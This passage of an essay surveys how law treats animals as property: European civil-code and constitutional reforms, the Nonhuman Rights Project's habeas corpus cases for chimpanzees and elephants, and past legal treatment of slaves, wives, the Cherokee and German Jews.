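Several European countries have changed how their civil codes, which set out their law of property, describe animals. Austria declared in 1988 that animals are not things, as did Germany in 1990 and Switzerland in 2003. All three codes still apply the rules about things to animals unless another law provides otherwise. In 2015 France began to describe animals as "living beings gifted with sensitivity", in Cupp's translation, but it also kept them under the law of property.

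The practical changes mostly concern pets. In Austria and Germany, a person who injures a cat may have to pay vet bills far above the cat's market value, which partly solves the problem the Texas court left in place. Creditors in Germany normally cannot seize a pet. When a Swiss couple separate and both want the dog, a court can give it to whoever will look after it better. The Swiss rule applies only to animals kept at home and not for profit, so it excludes farm animals. French farmers continued to buy, sell and slaughter animals as before.

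Switzerland's history also counts against the idea that legal status has to change first. In 1978 the country passed the law that ended battery cages, and the cages were gone by the end of 1991, more than a decade before animals stopped being classed as things under the civil code.

Constitutional clauses have done more. In 2002 Germany added animals to an article of its constitution that obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The clause puts a duty on the state but gives no animal a right, although the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Rights of Animals*, described it as a guarantee of animal rights. The German constitution also protects freedom of research, art and religion, which an ordinary welfare statute could not easily limit. After 2002 animal protection was a constitutional value too, so judges could weigh it against those freedoms.

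Farm animals gained something too. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the rules on small-group cages for hens because the government had not properly consulted its own animal welfare commission. German law also forbids killing an animal without a reasonable ground, and in 2019 the Federal Administrative Court, citing the constitutional clause, held that hatcheries' economic interest was not a sufficient ground for killing male chicks from egg-laying breeds. The court let hatcheries continue until they had a workable way to test eggs for the chick's sex, and parliament then banned the practice from 2022.

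This ruling is hard to fit into Francione's theory. The hatcheries owned the chicks, every hatchery killed them, and killing them was the efficient way to produce eggs, yet the court decided that efficiency did not justify the killing. Francione could reply that the outcome was a ban, which is the kind of reform he recommends, and that Germans still kill tens of millions of pigs a year because the law counts meat as a reasonable ground. But Germany achieved the ban while still treating animals as property, and egg producers bore the cost.

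The wording of a constitution is a poor guide to how well animals are protected. The Swiss constitution has protected the dignity of living beings since 1992, which sounds grander than the German clause. Yet Stucki cites a Swiss regulation that required hatcheries killing chicks to use a fast method, such as shredding or gassing, and forbade stacking the chicks on top of one another. Switzerland later outlawed shredding but not gassing. For experiments on monkeys, by contrast, Switzerland was more protective than Germany. In 2009 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld a refusal to license two experiments on macaques in Zurich, giving weight to the animals' dignity, whereas German courts let similar research in Bremen go ahead.

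Even so, official recognition that animals matter for their own sake can change what people other than their owners may do to protect them. In 2018 a German appeal court in Naumburg upheld the acquittal of activists who had entered a pig farm at night to film illegal conditions. Stucki reads the judgment as allowing private people to defend an animal's protected interests even against its owner. An American activist who did the same in a state with an ag-gag law could be prosecuted under that law.

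### Reforms that keep the owner

Sunstein doubts that the word "property" matters much in itself. In *Slaughterhouse Jive*, his New Republic review of one of Francione's books, he points out that the law already limits what owners may do, and that owning a dog lets you sue anyone who hurts it. He still calls the idea of animals as mere property an anachronism, because the words people use may affect how they treat animals.

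Cupp would keep animals as property and continue to protect them through welfare laws, but he would strengthen those laws. He wants courts and legislatures to say openly that animals are a distinct kind of personal property because they can feel pain and distress. He would describe the protections as human responsibilities rather than as rights. He also warns other supporters of the welfare approach that it must "evolve or die". In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said that animals deserve exactly the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation rose from 25% in 2008 to 32% in 2015. Only about 5% of Americans called themselves vegetarians in 2012, so most of those who gave this answer presumably ate meat.

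Favre goes further and would create a new category of "living property", whose members have legal rights against their owners. He grades these rights by who can enforce them. A right is weak if only a prosecutor can act on it, strong if private people can, and "preferred" if the animal can sue in its own name through a court-appointed lawyer. North Carolina's law on civil suits against cruelty creates strong rights for the animals it covers. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group, used this law in *ALDF v. Woodley* to remove more than 300 dogs from a couple's home, and the court transferred ownership to the group.

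Favre's list of eight rights includes adequate living space, a suitable owner, and the ability to own property and to sue. He suggests that when an animal sells for more than $10,000, a tenth of the price should go into a trust for its benefit. He keeps sheep and thinks fences do them little harm, but he says a sow that has never put her snout into dirt has not fully lived as a pig. He would allow commercial farming only if it gave animals' interests considerably more weight than it does now. He says the interests the law recognizes will depend on which ones can attract enough political support. A new legal category could therefore hold new rights, but reformers would still need political support to establish them.

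The British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane defends the ownership of animals on moral grounds in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012). He bases rights on interests, and argues that animals have rights against suffering and killing because they have a strong interest in avoiding both. Most animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake, he argues, because they do not form and revise plans for their lives as adult humans do. Someone may therefore own, keep and sell a sheep without wronging it, as long as he does not hurt or kill it. Such an owner would have far fewer rights over his animals than a farmer has now, and could not raise them for slaughter. In practice, owners who could not kill their animals would rarely find it worth breeding them, so few farmed animals would remain.

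The Canadian legal scholar Angela Fernandez (2020), in *Not Quite Property, Not Quite Persons*, proposes that the law treat animals as both quasi-property and quasi-persons. She offers this as a temporary compromise that judges could accept now, and concedes that "quasi" may remind Americans of when their constitution counted a slave as three-fifths of a person. Sharisse Kanet, in *Legal Patiency*, suggests a third category, the "legal patient", for sentient beings that are neither persons nor property. Prall thinks the order of reforms matters more than the label, and would have courts and legislatures first recognize basic rights to bodily integrity, some liberty and probably life, whether or not personhood follows.

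### Do animals already have legal rights?

Fernandez's proposal assumes that animals have some legal rights today. In *Standing for Animals (with Notes on Animal Rights)*, Sunstein (2000) says it is entirely clear that they do. If a right is legal protection against harm, then a law against beating horses gives horses a right. He argues that such rights are thin because enforcement is weak and there are huge exceptions for farming, hunting and research. His least controversial remedy is to let private people sue on an animal's behalf to enforce existing laws. To discourage frivolous suits, he would make the people who bring them pay the other side's legal fees.

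Many lawyers deny that welfare laws give animals rights, because a duty that concerns an animal need not be owed to it. A rule against damaging a historic building, for example, gives the building no rights. Stucki answers that modern welfare laws are different because legislators pass them for the animals' own sake. Under the theory that rights protect interests, a being that matters in itself has a claim-right if a duty exists in order to protect its interests. She adds that such a right remains mostly theoretical until a court recognizes it, and few courts have done so.

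Stucki calls the rights that can be found in existing welfare law *simple* rights. Some of them protect only minor interests. A pig in the EU could be said to have a right to stunning before slaughter, but it has no right not to be slaughtered. Others protect something important, such as freedom from suffering, but almost any human interest, including taste and profit, can override them. *Fundamental* rights, like human rights, protect basic interests, and no one may override them without a weighty reason. Stucki thinks animals need fundamental rights. These could still be overridden, but a farmer would have to show more than that a practice is profitable.

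Her distinction explains why Sunstein and Francione disagree about the same statutes. Animals have legal rights in Sunstein's sense, but these rights are so easy to override that Francione sees no point in counting them. The question hardly arises for broiler chickens, because American law imposes so few duties for their benefit that there is little basis for even a simple right.

### What the owner adds

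Ownership favors farmers by default, since they may do anything to a pig that the law doesn't forbid. It also gives them a reason to oppose new restrictions. The costs of a new welfare rule fall on a fairly small number of owners who know what they stand to lose, while the animals that would benefit cannot vote or donate to a campaign. Part of the political power that Garner blames for weak laws therefore comes from ownership.

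The law makes exceptions for some owned animals and not for others. Ownership cannot explain this difference, but affection explains much of it. Cupp reports that Americans' spending on pets rose from $28.5 billion in 2001 to about $58 billion in 2014. Most Americans have lost touch with farm animals, however. Farms employed 41% of American workers in 1900, but by 2012 only about a million of the country's 313 million people called farming their main occupation.

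Greyhound racing shows that public affection for an animal can defeat a small industry. Racing dogs were commercial property, and at some tracks they spent 18 hours a day or more in small cages. In 2018, 69% of Florida's voters approved a ban on greyhound racing, although the state had most of the country's remaining tracks. Most of these voters knew and liked dogs, and few would miss the races. The same conditions don't hold for broiler chickens, since hardly any voters have met one and most buy chicken.

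Humans are not owned, and they already hold the fundamental rights that Stucki wants for animals and can enforce them in court. Freedom from ownership alone did not protect the whales. The Navy did not own them or want anything from them, but they were in the way of something that the people deciding the case valued more. In the harsher economic outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans who need land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably would also be in the way.

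## Why have courts refused to treat animals as persons?

Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organization founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has asked courts to recognize one fundamental right, bodily liberty, for a few chimpanzees and elephants. It has lost every case that an American court has decided. Judges have given two main reasons: animals cannot bear legal duties, and animals are not human. Either reason is enough to reject an elephant's claim, but the two have different consequences for humans with very limited abilities.

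### Why habeas corpus, and why elephants

Habeas corpus is a court procedure for testing whether someone is lawfully detained. It avoids the problem of standing that defeats most lawsuits for animals, because New York lets anyone file a petition on a detainee's behalf. Webber (2017), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, accepted that the Nonhuman Rights Project could bring such a case if the procedure covered chimpanzees. Habeas corpus applies to private captors as well as governments. Judges decide its scope, so the project did not have to persuade a legislature. Judges had also once used it to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

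The project's petitions asked courts to recognize that the chimpanzees had a right to liberty, and argued that the detention itself was unlawful. They did not ask for better conditions or accuse the animals' owners of breaking any welfare law. Eugene Fahey, a retired New York judge who took part in two of the cases, explains this strategy in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026), which he filed in Hawaiʻi.

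The project argues that habeas corpus protects autonomy, which its lawyer in Michigan defined as "self determined behavior based on freedom of choice", and that some animals are autonomous. It chose its animals to suit this argument. Jane Goodall and other primatologists gave evidence that chimpanzees plan ahead, make tools, deceive rivals and recognize themselves in mirrors. Elephant experts described how the animals cooperate, remember and stand guard over their dead.

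There was probably a practical reason too. A California sanctuary offered to take one of the elephants at no cost, so a victory would have deprived a zoo of only one exhibit, whereas a victory for pigs would have threatened an industry.

### Rights in exchange for duties

Tommy, the first chimpanzee whose case reached an appeal court, lived in a cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, New York. His owner, Patrick Lavery, said Tommy had cable television and a stereo. A trial judge refused the petition on Tommy's behalf in December 2013, and a year later all five appeal judges agreed.

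Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, conceded that the lack of any precedent for freeing an animal did not settle the case, because courts had extended habeas corpus before. Drawing on two articles by Cupp, she argued mainly from social contract theory, under which society extends rights to its members in exchange for their stated or implied agreement to accept responsibilities. She concluded that it would be inappropriate to give chimpanzees the right to liberty that humans have, because they cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for their actions.

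The court also relied on *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quoted the jurist John Salmond as defining a person as any being capable of "rights and duties". Salmond had actually written "rights or duties". When the project later pointed out the mistake, the dictionary's editor agreed to correct it. Under Salmond's definition, a being that could hold rights but not bear duties would still be a person.

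Some humans cannot bear duties either. Peters wrote in a footnote that they keep their rights because "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". She added that nothing in the decision should limit the rights of any human.

The project filed new petitions for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. A different appeal court rejected them in 2017 as repeats of the old ones, but it also addressed the project's point that infants and comatose patients have legal rights without understanding any duty. Webber replied that they "are still human beings, members of the human community".

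In 2018 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear the case. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, Fahey (2018) agreed with that outcome because the petitions were repeats, but he thought the lower courts had reasoned badly. He wrote that nobody would object to a habeas petition for a baby, or for a parent with dementia. He borrowed the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between a moral agent, who can choose to act as morality requires, and a moral patient, whom others can wrong. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. If the inability to bear duties does not exclude a baby, it cannot be the reason for excluding a chimpanzee, which leaves species as the only ground.

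Fahey would have asked whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty and based the answer on what chimpanzees are like. He rejected the choice between person and thing as too simple, much as Kurki does. He concluded that a chimpanzee might not be a person but is "not merely a thing".

### Happy the elephant

The Court of Appeals did hear the next case, which concerned Happy, a wild-born Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. She was the first elephant known to recognize herself in a mirror. Two other elephants fatally injured her companion, a later companion fell ill and died, and from 2006 she lived alone in an enclosure of about an acre. The zoo's experts said that she was healthy and used to her keepers, and that moving her could do her lasting harm.

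In June 2022 the court ruled against her by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore's (2022) opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* repeated the argument about duties but put more weight on species. She wrote that habeas corpus "protects the right to liberty of humans because they are humans". An animal's intelligence or autonomy therefore makes no difference.

DiFiore also thought the project had undermined its own case by asking for Happy to be moved to a sanctuary, where she would still be captive. In New York, habeas corpus generally leads to immediate release. Fahey had argued in 2018 that the lower courts misread the precedent on this point, since a prisoner could use habeas corpus to transfer from one kind of institution to another. Judges had also used it to move children from one guardian to another.

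The majority worried most about the consequences of recognizing Happy's liberty. DiFiore wrote that it would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", because it would put property rights, farming, medical research and even pet ownership in doubt. She asked about cows, pigs and chickens, which people routinely confine far more tightly than the zoo confined Happy. She thought any change should come from the legislature.

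Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented, thought the case did not depend on whether Happy was a person. Like Sunstein, he thought laws protecting animals already give them rights, and he argued that the holder of a right need not have duties. Federal law forbids people to capture bald eagles, for example, although the eagles have no duties in return. He would have sent the case back for a hearing, at which a judge would weigh the harm to Happy against the value of her captivity to the zoo and to society. He thought that value was close to nothing, since the zoo had decided in 2006 not to acquire any more elephants.

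Judge Jenny Rivera would have ordered the move to a sanctuary without a further hearing. She called the majority's reasoning circular because it granted the right to humans for being human and denied it to animals for not being human.

Neither dissenter would have helped farmed animals. Wilson said a domestic animal could not make a case like Happy's because breeding has adapted it to life with people, and domestication "implies confinement". Rivera listed chickens among the species that live with humans, "at times comfortably". DiFiore called this distinction between domestic and other animals arbitrary, and she was right about broilers, many of which are lame because of their breeding.

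A pig would probably lose under Wilson's weighing test even without a special rule for domestic animals, because the money a farmer makes from confining it would count against it. Happy had a chance because her captivity had so little value to anyone.

### The record since 2022

The project has kept losing in other states. In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court voted 6–0 to reject a petition on behalf of five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. It held that only a person can use the state's habeas corpus procedure and that an elephant, however intelligent, is not a person.

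In Michigan the project acted for seven chimpanzees at a private zoo. The state's Court of Appeals ruled against them in October 2025 because the common law treats animals as property. It refused to make an exception for intelligent animals, saying the exception would have "no natural stopping point". The state's Supreme Court declined to take the case in July 2026, as reported in Michigan Advance's *Michigan Supreme Court declines to hear habeas corpus case for chimpanzees* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch, the only member to dissent, objected to the lower court's use of social contract theory and wanted to explore the issue further.

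On 5 October 2026, Pennsylvania's Superior Court cancelled oral argument and dismissed an appeal about five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh Zoo, in a short order that does not bind later courts. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, wrote, "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." A chattel is a movable piece of property, and the Great Writ is habeas corpus.

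That sentence is historically wrong, since courts did use habeas corpus to free people who were legally chattels. The trial judge reasoned more carefully, and the Superior Court adopted that reasoning. The judge relied on a Pennsylvania statute under which "person" includes corporations, partnerships, trusts and natural persons, and took "natural person" to mean a human being.

The latest case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two elephants aged 51 and 41 at the Honolulu Zoo. A trial court dismissed the petition in 2024, an appeal court upheld the dismissal in January 2026, and the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court heard the project's appeal on 9 November. According to Angarone's *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (2026), the project asked only for a ruling that the elephants are eligible for a hearing on whether they should go free. The court had not ruled by 12 November,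 when Hawaiʻi Public Radio last updated Ladao's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (2026).

### What Cecilia and Estrellita won

Courts in Latin America have gone further. In November 2016 María Alejandra Mauricio, a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted a habeas corpus petition on behalf of Cecilia, a chimpanzee who had lived alone in a concrete enclosure at the Mendoza zoo since her companions died. The judge ordered the zoo to send Cecilia to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the following April.

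Mauricio held that great apes are legal subjects that can hold rights but cannot exercise them, which is how Argentine law traditionally described young children. She based the decision partly on the public's constitutional right to a healthy environment and did not give Cecilia human rights in general. Her ruling came from a trial court, so it did not bind other Argentine judges. Cecilia is still the clearest case of an animal leaving captivity through habeas corpus.

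Estrellita, a woolly monkey in Ecuador, did not benefit from her own court case. A librarian had kept her at home for 18 years, although keeping a wild animal was illegal. In 2019 officials seized Estrellita and took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian, who did not know she had died, filed a habeas corpus petition to get her back.

Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and in January 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled seven to two that these rights also protect individual wild animals. It found that the officials had violated Estrellita's rights by moving her without considering her needs, as had the people who earlier took her from the forest. It told the environment ministry to write rules for such cases and the legislature to prepare a law on animal rights. The court also accepted that humans may eat other animals, so the ruling did little for pigs and chickens.

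Other foreign rulings vary. In 2017 a chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to a bear named Chucho, but the decision was overturned, and the country's Constitutional Court later ruled that animals could not use the procedure. In 2020, in a case that did not involve habeas corpus, the Islamabad High Court ordered a zoo to give up an elephant and declared that animals have natural rights.

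### Infants, companies and rivers

The duties argument has trouble explaining why anyone who cannot understand a duty has rights. Infants are the usual example, but a defender could say the law gives them rights because most will later bear duties. A woman born with a profound cognitive disability may never bear any, yet the law also protects her life and liberty. Wilson argued that a social contract cannot explain this, because neither the woman nor an infant can agree to one. Other humans' ability to agree does not solve the problem, since in social contract theory members of a species cannot bind each other without consent.

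Peters and Webber both reply, in effect, that rights depend on whether the human community, rather than each individual, can bear duties. Humans as a group can, so everyone born into the group shares the rights. Seventeen philosophers attacked this reply in Andrews, Comstock and colleagues' *Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant* (2018). They argued that if the capacity for duties is what matters, species is only a rough guide to who has it. Humans also belong to a genus and to a family that includes chimpanzees, so the court owed an explanation for drawing the line at species. And if community means living in relationships with people, Tommy and Kiko already belonged, because humans had brought them in.

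Andrews and colleagues also thought the courts had misunderstood the social contract. In their view, the contract turns existing persons into citizens rather than creating persons. A foreign tourist, for example, has not joined the American social contract, but she can still challenge her detention by the police in New York.

Another reply, in keeping with Cupp's emphasis on human responsibility, is that parents and guardians answer for infants and disabled adults. But people can answer for animals too. If Tommy had escaped and bitten a neighbour, his owner would have had to pay, and a sanctuary that took him in would have accepted the same responsibility. This reply therefore does not distinguish Tommy from an infant.

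Companies fit the duties argument better than infants do, because they bear legal duties. Peters treated this as the reason they can be persons, and DiFiore added that companies are only constructs through which humans act. She also noted that habeas corpus does not protect companies, which cannot be detained. The example of companies therefore shows that a legal person need not be human, but not that it can lack duties.

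Rivers are harder to reconcile with the view that a legal person must be able to bear duties. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with rights, powers, duties and liabilities, as part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river. Two guardians act for it, one chosen by the government and the other by the Māori groups. The river can't understand duties, but it can have them in law because the statute appoints people to carry them out. A legislature could do the same for a chimpanzee. Webber dismissed the river as irrelevant to the meaning of "person" in New York. That may be right about precedent, but it doesn't address the argument that the law can supply the ability to bear duties.

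Making a river a legal person can also cause practical problems. After a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand gave the Ganges and Yamuna that status in 2017, the state government worried about who would pay if the rivers flooded and drowned people. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

| | Can understand and perform duties | Humans carry out duties on its behalf | Protected by habeas corpus in New York |
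|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Infant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adult with a profound cognitive disability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Only through humans | Yes | No |
| Chimpanzee | No, according to the courts | Possible | No |

In New York, the right to habeas corpus depends on being human, not on the capacity for duties or the presence of a responsible human. DiFiore's statement that humans have this right because they are human describes the law more accurately than the duties argument does, although Rivera is right that it gives no reason for the rule.

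### What each test would mean for humans

There is a good reason for a rule based on species, even if the reason is not biological, because officials who apply it do not have to grade people by ability. Suppose a man of fifty suffers a severe brain injury and will never again work, sign a contract or understand an accusation. Under a species rule, he keeps his right to challenge his detention, and no judge has to ask what he can still do. He would fail a test of whether he can accept responsibilities in exchange for his rights, and would then depend on Peters's footnote, which lets him rely on the abilities of other humans.

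A test based on capacities threatens the injured man's rights only if everyone has to pass it. Andrews and colleagues treat autonomy as sufficient for personhood but not necessary, so an elephant could qualify by being autonomous while the man kept his rights on some other ground. A test that everyone had to pass could also favour AI systems over some humans. If the proposals to give AI systems rights succeeded, a system able to perform contracts and pay damages might pass more easily than he could.

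To pass the courts' version of the duties test, a being must be able to answer for its conduct. An unemployed woman still passes, because she can obey the law and stand trial. But the justification for the test is an exchange in which society grants rights and gets something back. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to give back besides obeying the law, and someone who took the exchange seriously might conclude that society owed them less. That conclusion would not follow under the rule that humans have rights because they are human.

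Every human has the right to habeas corpus, but control over one's own affairs depends partly on mental capacity. A court can appoint a guardian to manage the money of a man who no longer understands it, and in some American states he can also lose his right to vote. Judges assess whether he understands enough to manage ordinary life. If AI systems made contracts and investments too complicated for any human to follow, similar reasoning could support putting ordinary adults under guardians. They would keep their basic rights, as infants do, while someone or something else ran their affairs.

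The species rule also depends on who controls it. Wilson thought humans should have greater rights than elephants "if only because we make the rules", and that we give rights to children and disabled people because we want to. In 1906, the zoo that later kept Happy displayed Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo, in its monkey house with an orangutan. Benga was human, but the zoo still exhibited him to a quarter of a million people. It let him go after Black ministers protested, and its director complained that the ministers only wanted publicity.

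## When have human beings been property or lost their legal standing?

Being human has often not been enough to secure the rights that New York's judges now attach to it. Many legal systems have let people own other people, and states have also barred free people from the courts. Some of these people were valuable to their rulers, while others were obstacles. Comparing their cases helps distinguish between the protection that comes from legal status and the protection that comes from being needed.

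### Slaves and oxen in Roman law

Gaius divided all human beings into free people and slaves, yet he grouped slaves with oxen, horses, mules and asses as property that Romans transferred by a ceremony called mancipation. The buyer took hold of the slave or the ox in front of at least five adult citizens, declared that it belonged to him, and struck a pair of scales with a piece of bronze. Romans transferred land in Italy in the same way, but they could hold the ceremony away from the land.

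The Lex Aquilia, a statute of the third century BC on damage to property, made the same grouping. In Scott's (1932) translation in *The Digest or Pandects*, anyone who unlawfully killed another person's slave or herd animal owed the owner the highest value the slave or animal had had in the past year. The jurists decided that pigs counted as herd animals but dogs did not. A free man could not use the ordinary action for his own wounds, because in law nobody owned his own limbs. If an animal injured him, he could claim his medical costs and lost work but nothing for disfigurement, because the law set no monetary value on a free person.

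Roman jurists held that a slave who stole something committed a legal wrong, but a mule that kicked somebody did not, because it lacked reason. The owner had much the same choice in both cases. He could pay for the damage or hand over the slave or animal.

In the second century AD, the emperor Antoninus Pius made a master who killed his own slave without good reason as liable as someone who killed another man's slave. When provincial governors asked about slaves who had fled to temples or to statues of the emperor, he ordered intolerably cruel masters to sell their slaves. *Book I. Of Persons* preserves his letter about the household of Julius Sabinus. In it, Antoninus insisted that masters' power should stay "unimpaired", and added that it was in masters' own interest for slaves with well-founded complaints to get relief.

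These rules look a lot like anti-cruelty law. Antoninus forbade severity that was excessive or had no cause, much as modern statutes forbid unnecessary suffering. Gaius defended him by arguing that people should not make bad use of their rights, which was also why the law stopped spendthrifts from managing their own property. The remedy for cruelty was to sell the slave to a different master, and the cruel master kept the sale price.

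But a Roman slave could start the process himself by running to a statue and telling an official what had happened, while a pig depends on somebody noticing. A slave could also leave slavery. An owner with full legal rights who formally freed a slave over thirty normally made him a Roman citizen, a status no owner can give an animal. Justinian's lawyers described slavery as contrary to natural right, though they also set out the rules for it.

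### The American slave as property and as defendant

In 1829 John Mann, of Edenton, North Carolina, shot at Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired from Elizabeth Jones, as she ran away from him. A jury found him guilty, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *State v. Mann*. According to the African American Intellectual History Society (AAIHS), legal historians regard the ruling as the law's starkest justification of the violence in slavery.

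In an opinion reproduced by the Caselaw Access Project, Judge Thomas Ruffin gave someone who hired a slave the same authority as the owner, because both wanted the slave's services. He then asked whether an owner could commit a crime by beating his own slave. He knew of no owner who had been prosecuted for it, and he took the "established habits and uniform practice of the country" as the best evidence of how much power masters needed. Animal cruelty laws that exempt customary farming practices also defer to owners' habits.

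Mann's opponents had compared a master to a parent or teacher, whom the law allows to use only moderate force. Ruffin rejected the comparison because a parent's authority exists for the good of the child, while the purpose of slavery is the master's profit. He wrote that nobody would work on those terms without being wholly in another's power, so a slave had to know that "there is no appeal from his master". He admitted that the principle was harsh and that everyone must reject it as a matter of morality. According to NCpedia, an encyclopedia of North Carolina, Ruffin was one of the largest planters in his area and enslaved many people.

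Ruffin expected slaves to be safe without the courts' help, protected by a few statutes, the affection of people raised together, neighbours' contempt for brutal masters, and "that all-powerful motive, the private interest of the owner". Pork producers use this last argument today. It was particularly weak in Lydia's case, because a man who hires a slave for a limited period has little reason to care what she will be worth afterwards. Ruffin left open whether Jones could claim compensation from Mann if the wound had permanently lowered Lydia's value, but he gave Lydia herself no claim.

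The law limited masters' power over their slaves. In *State v. Reed* (1823), one of Ruffin's predecessors denied that masters had the power over their slaves' lives that ancient Roman law had allowed. In *State v. Hoover* (1839), Ruffin himself upheld the death sentence of a master who had tortured an enslaved woman to death. American slaves thus had some legal protection against being killed, which farmed pigs do not have.

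The law also treated slaves as persons when they broke it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions* describes the case of Amy, an enslaved woman whom a jury convicted in 1859 of stealing a letter from the mail. Her lawyer argued that the statute did not cover her because it punished any "person" who stole a letter, and Amy was property. Chief Justice Roger Taney replied that a slave was protected as property for the owner's sake, but was also a person, and as a person "he is bound to obey the law".

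New York judges argued against Tommy the chimpanzee that rights come in exchange for duties. Amy's case is hard to reconcile with that argument, because she bore legal duties and faced prison for breaching one, yet received almost nothing in return.

Two years earlier, Taney had ruled that even free Black Americans had no access to the federal courts. Dred Scott, a slave from Missouri, sued for his freedom after his master had taken him to live where slavery was illegal. To sue in federal court, he had to be a citizen of a different state from the man who held him. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Taney held that descendants of enslaved Africans could not be citizens for this purpose. They had, "whether emancipated or not", only the rights that those in power chose to grant them. A state could make a free Black man its own citizen, but he still could not sue in federal court. Justice Benjamin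 Curtis, who dissented, pointed out that free Black men had been able to vote in five of the original states.

### Wives under coverture

An English or American woman lost much of her legal standing when she married. Under the doctrine of coverture, as the English jurist Blackstone explained in *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture, 1765*, husband and wife became one person in law, and the wife's legal existence was suspended or absorbed into his. If somebody injured her, she could sue only with her husband's agreement and in his name as well as hers. But a court could usually punish her separately for a crime.

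A wife was not a slave. Her husband had to provide her with necessities and had no legal right to sell her, and she could ask a court for protection against his violence. She could sue without him in the church courts, or in the ordinary courts if he had been banished, because the law then treated him as dead. Blackstone's summary was simpler than actual practice. He thought most of a wife's legal disabilities were for her own benefit, a view that Sarah Grimké, an American abolitionist, attacked in 1838.

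Wives' usefulness did not by itself give them legal standing, but it may have helped to end coverture. *Interjurisdictional Competition and the Married Women's Property Acts* reports that by about 1900 nearly every American state had let wives own property, make contracts and go to court independently. The economists Geddes and Lueck studied reforms made between 1850 and 1920 and found them more likely in richer, more urban states with more educated women. They argue that expanding markets raised the value of women's skills, and with it the benefit of letting women control their own work and earnings. Legislators also wanted to keep a family's property away from a bankrupt husband's creditors.

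Cities with many educated women also had more people to campaign for reform, so the pattern does not prove that economic change caused the reforms. But if Geddes and Lueck are right, wives gained rights because their work became more valuable, which is a worrying precedent for people whose work is losing its value.

### The Cherokee win in court

The Cherokee, a Native American nation in the south-east, did better in court than wives or slaves, but worse afterwards. Chief Justice John Marshall explained in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that European governments had once treated such nations with respect because Britain, France and Spain were rivals in North America and competed for Native allies with "rich presents". After the American Revolution the United States still wanted peace with the Cherokee but, in Marshall's words, "did not feel its necessity so strongly". By the late 1820s Georgia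 did not need the Cherokee and wanted their land, which turned out to contain gold.

In 1827 the Cherokee set up a constitutional government. Georgia responded with a series of statutes, which GAGenWeb's *Georgia Legislative Acts* reprints. The state added Cherokee territory to its counties, declared Cherokee law void and barred Cherokee people from being witnesses or parties in any lawsuit involving a white man. A second act in 1829 let Cherokee people be parties to these lawsuits but still barred them from testifying unless the white person lived in Cherokee country. In 1830 the legislature claimed the gold mines and ordered surveyors to divide the land into 160-acre lots.

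The rule that no Indian could testify against a white man made other rights useless. In *Myths of the Cherokee* (1900), the ethnologist James Mooney described how two white men ate supper with a Cherokee family and later, while the parents were out, drove the children from the house and burned it down. The family owned the house, but a judge dismissed the case because of the rule.

The Cherokee sued Georgia in the US Supreme Court, which decided in 1831 that it had no jurisdiction. They then got a hearing through the case of Samuel Worcester, a white missionary from Vermont. He had refused to obtain the licence that Georgia required of white people living in Cherokee country, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years' hard labour. Lawyers hired by the Cherokee Nation took his appeal to the Supreme Court, where Chief Justice Marshall ruled that the Cherokee were a distinct community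 on whose territory "the laws of Georgia can have no force".

It was a complete legal victory, but Georgia ignored it. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* describes what followed. President Andrew Jackson did not enforce the decision and told the Cherokee to leave or submit to Georgia. He wrote to a friend that the ruling "fell still born". Worcester stayed in prison until he accepted a pardon in January 1833. In 1835 a dissident Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the land, and the Senate approved it by a single vote despite protests from the elected Cherokee government. In 1838 the army rounded up nearly all the remaining Cherokee and marched them west, and thousands died.

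The Cherokee had treaties, good lawyers and a Supreme Court judgment, but no official would act on it. In the later twentieth century the Court returned to Marshall's reasoning, and *Worcester* became one of the strongest precedents that Native nations have.

### German Jews lose their citizenship

About half a million Jews lived in Germany when Hitler came to power in 1933. They had been citizens with equal rights since 1871, and many were doctors, lawyers or business owners. The Reich Citizenship Law of September 1935 created a higher class of "Reich citizens" reserved for people of German or related blood. Jews became mere subjects of the state, and a decree that November took away their right to vote and to hold public office. They could still own property, though officials and competitors forced many to sell their businesses for a fraction of their value.

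The government began deporting German Jews to the east in large numbers in October 1941. The Eleventh Decree under the citizenship law, issued on 25 November, stripped Jews living abroad of their nationality and transferred their property to the state. Officials counted most of occupied eastern Europe as abroad, so a deportee could lose her citizenship and her home when she crossed the border. Where a train stopped in territory Germany had annexed, the authorities confiscated the passengers' property under other rules. Tax offices auctioned the furniture, often to the former owners' neighbours. In July 1943 another decree made the police responsible for punishing Jews for crimes, without trial.

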